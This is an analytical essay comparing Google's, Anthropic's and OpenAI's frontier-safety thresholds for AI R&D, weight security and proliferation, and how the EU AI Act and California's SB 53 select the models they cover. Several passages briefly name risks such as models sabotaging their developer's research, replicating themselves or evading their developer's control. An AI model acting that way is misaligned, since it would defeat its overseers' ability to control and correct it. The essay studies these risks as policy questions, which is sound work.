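Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), from September, moved AI R&D to its own section. Proliferation was now one of three concerns, along with the concerns that models capable of AI R&D might undermine human control and that companies might deploy AI more widely and so take more risks. Version 3.1 (2026), from April, combined AI R&D with misalignment.

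Google no longer uses the word "proliferation", but it still warns that people might run a stolen model "without adequate control and oversight". It recommends stronger security for AI R&D than for any other ability.

| Threshold in version 3.1 | What a model must do to reach it | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| AI R&D acceleration | Has already helped AI progress become substantially faster than in the past | Level 3 |
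| AI R&D automation | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost | Level 4 |
| Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation | Adds to the expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |

The levels follow a scale from RAND, an American research institute. Level 2+ is meant to protect against insiders and well-funded attackers who don't work for a state. Level 3 adds measures to stop anyone from accessing the weights alone, and level 4 isolates the weights and strengthens the data centre. Google accepts that level 4 might slow innovation substantially.

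This ranking and Google's reasons for it fit the argument. Someone with unrestricted access to such a model could build more powerful ones. Google stops at level 3 for the acceleration threshold because it expects the speedup to come from models built into a company's workflows, and a thief who took only the weights wouldn't have those workflows. The post-training tests described earlier support this expectation, since better software sometimes helped more than a better model.

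Google has made the lower threshold harder to reach by changing its wording. In version 2.0 of its policy, the threshold covered a model that could speed up AI development, for example by doubling the pace, even if nobody had used it for that. Now the model must have been used to speed up AI development, and the policy doesn't give a figure for how much. A model stolen before Google used it for research might therefore not have reached the threshold that called for guarding it. Google sets earlier "alert thresholds" to reduce this risk.

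### When a similar model is already public

If a Google model reaches a misuse threshold, the company can consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. Google reasons that if those models are equally capable and have few safeguards, releasing one more probably adds little risk. The corresponding list of factors for AI R&D omits this comparison. It includes how well the safeguards work, how the model tends to behave, and how serious related incidents have been. Version 3.0 had the same difference, so combining AI R&D with misalignment didn't cause it.

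Google's only explanation is that deployment can lead to severe harm in different ways in the two cases. That makes sense for harm inside the company, because if a Google model sabotaged Google's own research, a similar public model would not reduce the damage. It makes less sense for help to outsiders, because how much a Google model would help a group train an uncontrolled system depends on what that group can already download, just as it does for a cyberattack.

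Read strictly, then, the deployment rule for AI R&D is tougher than the argument requires, because it could restrict a model that gives outsiders nothing new. It also avoids the ratchet described in the previous section. But both lists only give examples of what Google may consider, so the company can still make the omitted comparison.

The security rules do allow comparisons with other models, for AI R&D as well as misuse. Google may use less than the recommended level of security if public models with weaker security are about as capable. This follows from the earlier formula for copying, since a thief gains nothing by stealing what everyone already has. In version 2.0, Google applied this exception only where the widely available models had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. Google has since dropped that condition and now justifies the exception on the grounds that better security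 would achieve little.

Google may also accept a level of security that matches what other companies apply to similar models. This is harder to defend, because a rival's poorly secured model adds nothing to what outsiders have until someone steals it. Suppose two companies have equally good models, and each model has an independent 10% chance of being stolen in a given year. The chance that at least one is stolen is 19%. If one company cuts its risk to 1% and the other stays at 10%, that chance falls to 10.9%.

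Google says its recommendations will have limited value to society unless the whole field adopts them. In this example, a company acting alone removes over 40% of the risk. That benefit would be smaller if the company had many careless rivals, and would disappear once an equivalent model was public.

### Judging outsiders by Google's own progress

A company testing for a dangerous ability normally has to allow for outsiders who will try harder than its testers did to bring it out. Google makes an exception for AI R&D because it does not expect any other group to put significantly more effort into this work than Google does. It may therefore judge a model partly by how much the model has sped up Google's own progress.

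The assumption about effort is probably right, except perhaps for other frontier developers. But an outsider can put in far less effort than Google and still benefit more from the same model. Google's researchers already have expert colleagues, good tools and working code. A model might make them 10% faster, which would hardly show in the company's figures, but the same model might let a small group finish a project that it couldn't otherwise have attempted.

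The mistake could also go the other way, because Google has far more chips than a small group for running copies of the model and testing their ideas. Google's progress is therefore a reasonable guide to what the model would do for another large company, but not for a small group. Google also tests models directly for AI R&D skill, which helps, but a trial with outsiders would address the question better.

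### Anthropic's threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, sets one threshold for AI R&D. The threshold is met if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress becomes twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, and automation is plausibly a major reason.

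Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that this means doubling the pace of progress, not the productivity of researchers. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a year, for a combined ninefold increase. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase.

Both tests are about Anthropic's own work. The second still matters for proliferation, because when the pace of progress doubles, the same time lag means twice as large a capability gap. A stolen model would then give outsiders twice as large a gain, so this is a sensible time to strengthen security. But the threshold wouldn't cover a model that was very useful to outsiders without doubling anyone's pace. Anthropic acknowledges that it may make sense to add earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

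Anthropic's recommendations for models that meet the threshold do cover outsiders. A developer should be able to argue strongly that using or stealing the model would not make any users, even those backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That probably requires security at about RAND's level 4. Companies under a credible common safety regime would not need to protect their weights from one another. This exception matches the distinction between controlled and uncontrolled systems.

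However, these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone. On its own, it plans to do ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff. It promises to follow the stricter recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so too.

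Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays Nathan Calvin's objection that the company has abandoned its earlier commitment to slow down or stop on its own when it can't give enough assurance about the risks.

Anthropic has since concluded that it has met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which the company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had seen from current models. The day before the filing, the company had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold by itself.

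Acting on a forecast lets a developer respond earlier, because by the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. But outsiders can't check the forecast. METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report with access to the confidential version, and calculated from the report's figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

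Anthropic withheld the details of what was causing the speedup. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish cited commercial sensitivity and the risk of handing others "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is a concern about the proliferation of research methods rather than of a model. Withholding the details also makes it harder for anyone to judge how much the models themselves would help an outsider.

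Some of Anthropic's recent measures would make copying harder. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes highly restricted computing clusters for the company's most sensitive models, and a plan to move more research into similar environments to protect its methods. Another measure slows Anthropic itself but does nothing to keep its models from outsiders. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90.

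### OpenAI's threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of risk it tracks. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development.

OpenAI rates a model High for AI self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very able mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. A model is Critical if it can fully automate AI research, or if it lets OpenAI keep making a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Like Anthropic's threshold, these levels concern the developer's own researchers. OpenAI's High level is a lower bar than Anthropic's doubling, so it is more likely to catch a model that could help outsiders at an early stage.

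Self-copying gets less attention. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI put a model's attempts to replicate itself in a "research" category, separate from the risks with High and Critical levels. Google had an autonomy threshold in the first version of its framework but removed it in version 2.0, saying its work on misalignment covered most of the same risk. Neither company now has a threshold specifically for self-copying, although both would count some of the skills involved under cyberattacks.

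*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI may also relax its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions would slow a race to the bottom but wouldn't necessarily prevent one, because each company could loosen its safeguards and still be slightly stricter than the last.

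The effect on proliferation depends on how the rival releases its model. If the rival publishes the weights, OpenAI's safeguards on a similar model protect much less from then on. If the rival offers only hosted access, OpenAI would have relaxed its own rules in response to a danger that might be temporary.

In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework and that new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. A competitor that doesn't monitor its models avoids that expense, which is one reason companies are reluctant to act alone.

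### Which models the laws cover

Laws can bind every developer within their scope, and some build on these company policies. OpenAI (2026) explains in a separate document how its practices fit California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act.

Both laws select models mainly by the computing power used to train them. Under the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its abilities. SB 53's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

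An open-weight model just below the frontier could be above or below these thresholds. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, training takes roughly six operations per parameter the model uses to process it. The models in this table are hypothetical.

| Parameters used per step | Training tokens | Operations | Above the EU line? | Above California's line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
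| 50 billion | 30 trillion | 9 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 100 billion | 60 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 200 billion | 100 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

Many of the largest open-weight models use only a small share of their parameters at each step, so even a model with trillions of parameters might stay below California's threshold. Both laws' thresholds apply even to models whose weights are published. The AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

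Better algorithms also let later developers reach the same ability with less computing power. Suppose a closed model takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient each year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues used. Four months later, another developer could match it with about 8.5 × 10²⁵ operations, below California's threshold. After about two and a half years, an equally capable model would fall below the European threshold too. A distilled model might do so sooner.

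A fixed threshold for computing power can also cover too many models, because models well behind the frontier will exceed it as developers spend more on training. Computing power shows roughly how much a developer invested, but not how far the model exceeds what outsiders already have.

People who adapt existing models are even further below these thresholds. The post-training project by Zhou and colleagues used at most around 10²² operations, roughly a thousandth of the European threshold. In practice, the laws can influence such a project mainly through the original model's developer, and only before that developer publishes the model.

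The two laws also treat the ability itself differently. The EU's code of practice includes automating AI R&D among the capabilities developers should consider. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk through a short list of things a model might do. The list includes giving expert help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and evading its developer's control, but not helping someone build another AI system.

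SB 53 applies its own version of marginal risk by excluding information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore can't claim this exclusion on the grounds that another company's model provides the same dangerous information, an argument that Google's misuse policy sometimes allows.

Neither law prohibits developers from publishing the weights of a model above its threshold. Mathur reports that Amodei wants to go further by letting regulators block training, internal use and commercial release where the risks are unacceptable, and by limiting the use of AI to improve AI. According to the same article, Amodei estimates that US models are generally six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A national law that slowed only US developers would reduce that lead.

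OpenAI has proposed limits based on ability instead of computing power. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before a model exceeded each limit. OpenAI would set the limits largely by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. This would account for better algorithms. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity could therefore badly underestimate the ability of a model like GLM-5.3, whose improvements over GLM-5.2 came entirely from post-training.
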